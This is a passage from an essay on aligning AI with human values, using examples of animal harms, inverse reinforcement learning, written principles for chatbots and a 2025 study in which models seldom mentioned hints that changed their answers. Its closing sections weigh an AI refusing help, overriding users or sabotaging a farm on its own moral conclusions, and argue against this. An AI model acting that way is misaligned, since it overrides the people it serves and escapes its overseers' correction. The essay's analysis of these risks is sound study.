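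These results come from simulations of 20 artificial people, so the number of generations means little outside the model. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also say their implementation is unlikely to be fully correct, and they note that people can close the gap in other ways. The father could love his child less, or decide that his child is an exception. He could also live with the inconsistency, as many people do.

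The broadest principle in the model covers all people but no animals. If a woman has a large attachment to her dog, no principle covers it, so adjusting the weights cannot reduce the gap or extend her concern to pigs. Suppose a designer adds a principle that covers all animals, and the woman knows ten animals but loves only the dog, with $\phi = 1$. The first adjustment raises the weight on that principle from 0 to 0.1, which benefits pigs. If the designer also adds a principle for pets, that principle can account for her whole attachment and leave pigs at zero. Many people seem to have settled on a separate principle for pets, as did the chatbots that refused to write about killing dogs but complied for pigs.

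### Inferring one value from another

People's values also depend on each other as means and ends, and de Font-Reaulx proposes that a learner should use this. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, ordinary IRL may conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding. It wouldn't learn that she wants to avoid flu, and so couldn't predict what she would want in other situations where flu is a risk. His formula separates the two:

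$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$V(o)$ is how much a person values outcome $o$, and $r(o)$ is how much she values it for its own sake. The impact terms add up the difference she believes $o$ makes to other things she cares about. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, being well is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 2%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 2, so the vaccination is worth 8 to her even though she places no value on the injection for its own sake.

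The same reasoning lets a learner predict values that nobody has shown. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and safety. He thinks a machine could predict people's attitudes to unprecedented catastrophes in the same way. He proposes a formula and illustrates it with examples, but doesn't test it on data.

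Moral reasoning could help with neglect that rests on a false belief about the victim. Suppose a shopper gives suffering a weight of −3 per unit wherever it occurs, but believes that fish feel nothing. She then assigns zero suffering to a salmon's death, so her purchases show no concern for salmon. A learner could correct for this if it recovered the −3 and the belief separately and replaced the belief, but not if it recovered only the zero. If the new belief is that a salmon has an even chance of suffering one unit, each death has an expected value of −1.5. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should act on what people want or on what they would want with accurate beliefs, and gives the example of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

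The method does much less to correct indifference. If the shopper cares only about human suffering, a salmon's death doesn't affect anything she values, and the correct inference is that she gives it zero weight. She may value some animals as means, as a gardener values toads for eating slugs, but only until she finds something that serves the purpose better.

### From what people do to what machines should do

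So far the principles have come from observing people. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that observation can't be enough. Their earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a designer who teaches a machine ethics by having it observe behaviour derives an *ought* from an *is*. People's racist conduct doesn't make racism right, and no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what anyone should do.

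A designer can answer the charge by adding a premise, such as "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but ask what justifies the premise. The charge therefore applies to a designer who treats a learned reward function as a moral guide without giving a moral reason for it, but not to everyone who uses IRL. Russell, for example, gives moral reasons for serving people's preferences.

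Kim and colleagues also doubt that better data would help. Biases affect people's ethical decisions without their noticing, and professional ethicists are as vulnerable to irrelevant influences as other people. Selecting unbiased data would require a standard for what counts as bias, which can't come from the data.

Their solution is a hybrid in which ethical theory supplies the principles and observation supplies the facts. A machine's decision takes the form of an *action plan*, which is an action together with the reasons for it. Each principle implies a *test proposition* that must be true if the plan is ethical, and the machine checks it by observing the world. Their generalization principle, for instance, requires that

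$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\wedge C(a)\wedge A(a)\Big)$$

An agent $a$ with reasons $C$ for doing $A$ must be able to believe rationally that everyone with those reasons could do $A$ while the reasons still held for $a$. Suppose someone steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install better security and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails this test. Whether shops would react this way is a factual question that a machine could answer by asking shopkeepers.

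They add principles of maximizing utility and respecting autonomy. The autonomy principle forbids interfering with another agent's ethical action plans without informed consent, and they give enslavement as an extreme violation. In ancient Athens, a machine that followed this principle would have condemned slavery after observing only that slaves make plans and act for reasons, even if every citizen approved of it. A learner trained on the citizens' conduct would have inherited their acceptance of slavery.

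The three principles protect toads less well. "I take the short road because it saves two minutes" passes the generalization test, since the road would still save two minutes if everyone took it. The autonomy principle protects beings that act for reasons, which toads presumably don't. The utility principle protects toads only if the designer includes them among those affected. Kim and colleagues don't claim that their three principles are exhaustive, so a designer could add one for animals, but the machine wouldn't find it by itself.

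Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz earlier proposed a hybrid that keeps IRL but uses written rules to constrain what the machine learns. Kim and colleagues largely agree with it, but ask what the machine still learns within the constraints. If that includes ethical norms, the machine is again deriving an *ought* from an *is*. This matters for neglect because a constraint protects only the beings its author thought of, and the machine inherits people's attitudes to all the others.

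Hooker (2024), in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, asks whether anyone can write such principles precisely enough, as his own approach requires. He answers that they already take the context into account, so they don't need lists of exceptions. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, are less confident about explicit rules. They argue that nobody has managed to define "harm" for a robot that may meet any situation, and that rules can conflict, as in Isaac Asimov's story of a robot that stands still because moving in either direction might break one of its laws. They favour combining learning with explicit principles, but leave open whose principles to use.

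### Written principles for chatbots

Chatbot developers already use a looser hybrid. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticizes and rewrites its own draft replies using a list of principles in ordinary English. A model then uses the principles to judge which of two replies is better, and these judgements replace many of the human ratings. Tennant and colleagues also describe *model specs*, documents that set out rules for a model in plain language, such as protecting people's privacy. They note that this approach assumes the model has a general ability to reason about such rules.

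Written principles can include a concern that annotators never show. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally among the considerations Claude should weigh. It doesn't settle which beings those are or how much they count. OpenAI's stated mission is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and a system trained for that alone would protect animals only as far as humans benefit from protecting them or care about them.

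In the harvesting test, most of the models spared animals only when their instructions mentioned being a moral agent. This suggests that a general written principle may have little effect unless something reminds the model of it when it chooses. The test can't show what any company's document contributed, because the models also differed in many other ways.

### Reasons or justifications

A machine that reasons about morality might reach new conclusions, or might only produce better excuses for old ones. People do both. Kim and colleagues cite research in which slow, analytical thinking often led people away from unethical decisions, although professional ethicists remain biased despite their training.

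Reasoned discussion can also change conduct. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Bradford Cokelet, working with Peter Singer, assigned university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of those who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had discussed charity. The share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and didn't change in the second. The researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments, an optional video or the conversation caused the changes.

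It is hard to tell whether the reasoning a model writes out determines its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The questions were mostly factual, but there is no obvious reason why moral reasoning would be more faithful. More capable models also did not consistently condemn more of the remarks about using animals.

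Changing the premises would directly test whether moral reasoning affects a model's conclusions. Researchers could give a model an argument for sparing salmon that depends on their feeling pain, then the same argument with evidence that they feel nothing. If the model gives the same advice about eating salmon both times, the argument did not affect its advice. A second test would apply the species-overlap argument to a practice that the model's developers approve of and to one they condemn. A model that finds flaws only in the argument against the approved practice is defending the views it was trained to hold. A model could pass both tests and still be wrong, because it could reason well from bad premises.

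### Advice to Archimedes

Yudkowsky's *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) illustrates this problem with an imaginary telephone to Archimedes, in the third century BC, that transmits the speaker's way of thinking instead of the words. If you advise giving women the vote, you are repeating what your own culture regards as wise politics, so Archimedes hears the equivalent from his culture, which is to install a virtuous tyrant.

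Arguments don't get around this. If you construct a careful philosophical case for equality from neutral premises, you are really looking for reasons to believe what your era already believes. Archimedes then hears an equally careful case for the privileges of wealthy landowners. Yudkowsky points out that someone must once have turned against slavery without already wanting to, so that person can't have done it by searching for arguments against slavery.

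Written principles may also inherit the moral blind spots of their time. A developer today may include animal welfare because educated people around him increasingly care about it. Developers in ancient Athens who chose principles the same way would have written down what decent Athenians believed, including that masters should be kind to their slaves. Their machine might then have reasoned flawlessly about how kindly to treat slaves without questioning slavery itself.

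The policies that do get through are those that don't depend on knowing the answer. In Yudkowsky's example, if you have seriously questioned your own culture's way of finding things out, Archimedes hears serious doubts about his. In the follow-up, *Chronophone Motivations*, Yudkowsky explains that the purpose is to find ways of thinking that would improve our own era too, and that anything obvious to us comes out as something obvious to Archimedes.

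Looking for overlap may be such a policy. It means asking which beings people treat differently, what reason they give, and whether the reason fits the cases. The Greeks could have used it, and Aristotle came close. He justified slavery by a supposed difference in people's capacity to deliberate, but admitted that nature often fails to match bodies and souls as it intends, so that some slaves have the souls of free men. He could have argued against slavery from his own premises, but he concluded only that some people were wrongly enslaved.

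The objection that reasoning starts from inherited premises is partly right. A machine that reasons from Athenian premises can find contradictions that Athenians overlooked, but it still needs some premise to decide which side of a contradiction to reject. A system could search many more cases for such contradictions than any philosopher, and report them without first determining which practice they would lead it to condemn. But this search would not reveal a harm that people's principles don't cover.

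### Acting on a conclusion that people reject

A system that reaches a sound conclusion its users reject can tell them what it concluded, refuse to help, or act on the conclusion anyway. The table shows the number of toads killed per 1,000 trips on the toad road under each option.

| What the route planner does | Drivers who care but hadn't heard of the toads | Drivers who know and don't care |
|---|---|---|
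| Follows the learned weight of zero and mentions nothing | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mentions the toads and lets the driver choose | 36 | 1,762 |
| Mentions the toads and refuses to plan the short route | 36 | 1,762 |
| Drives the long way whatever the driver wants | 0 | 0 |

Advice is nearly enough for people who would care if they knew about the harm. Refusing adds nothing in the drivers' case because they can find the short road themselves. Refusing matters more when users need the system's help, for example to design a more crowded salmon farm. But then it also limits what people can do, and if a few companies' systems do most such work, their refusals begin to restrict people as a law would, without any legislature having passed one.

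Kim and colleagues' account of autonomy gives a good reason to intervene when someone is about to act against her own plan. Suppose a woman who wants to catch a bus has decided to cross the street only if no cars are coming. She starts to cross, and a bystander pulls her out of the path of a car she hasn't seen. He uses force, but he doesn't violate her autonomy, because she hadn't planned to cross in front of a car. A planner that takes a longer route for a driver who has asked it to avoid killing animals is in a similar position, provided that it tells her.

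Kim and colleagues also hold that interfering with an unethical plan doesn't violate autonomy, since such a plan lacks coherent reasons. They have cases like self-defence in mind. But the rule is dangerous, because a machine that concluded that pig farming is unethical could use it to justify sabotaging a farm.

How confident would it have to be? If acting does an amount of good $G$ when the conclusion is right and an amount of harm $L$ when it is wrong, a system that is right with probability $q$ does better to act than to wait when

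$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{L}{G}$$

At 90% confidence, intervening is expected to prevent more harm than it causes if the harm from a mistake, $L$, is less than nine times the harm a correct intervention would prevent, $G$. But the 90% is the system's own estimate. If only half the conclusions it holds with that confidence are right, $L$ must be less than $G$. Outsiders can't yet check such estimates well for moral questions, because the obvious check is whether people agree with the conclusions, and in these cases they don't.

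Human control also matters for $L$. People can argue with a reformer, vote against her or wait for her to retire, but many copies of one system share the same mistake and act on it at once. A system that overrides people when it is confident they are wrong will do so whether it has correctly identified a wrong like slavery or wrongly concluded that something like eugenics is justified, and people may be unable to stop it in either case.

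Waiting also has victims, who have no say in it. Williams puts the number of pigs killed in the United States at a hundred million a year, so a decade of patient persuasion means about a billion dead pigs. If pigs matter even moderately, that is a very great harm to accept for the sake of human control. It would justify much more pressure through advice, public argument and law. It is a weaker reason to let machines act on their own judgement, since a system that can escape human control to help pigs can also escape it to act on any other conclusion.

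For now, people should grant the authority openly. A legislature, or a company that publishes its rules, can tell a system to avoid serious harm to animals when users would lose little, and can withdraw the instruction if it proves mistaken. If the legislature shares a blind spot, it will not issue such an instruction, and a system that notices the blind spot can safely respond only by giving advice. Training may discourage even that if guidelines against lecturing lead annotators to rate such advice lower. Developers could instead reward a short, accurate mention of the harm when it is relevant to the request, which would add a sentence to some replies and leave the decision with the user.
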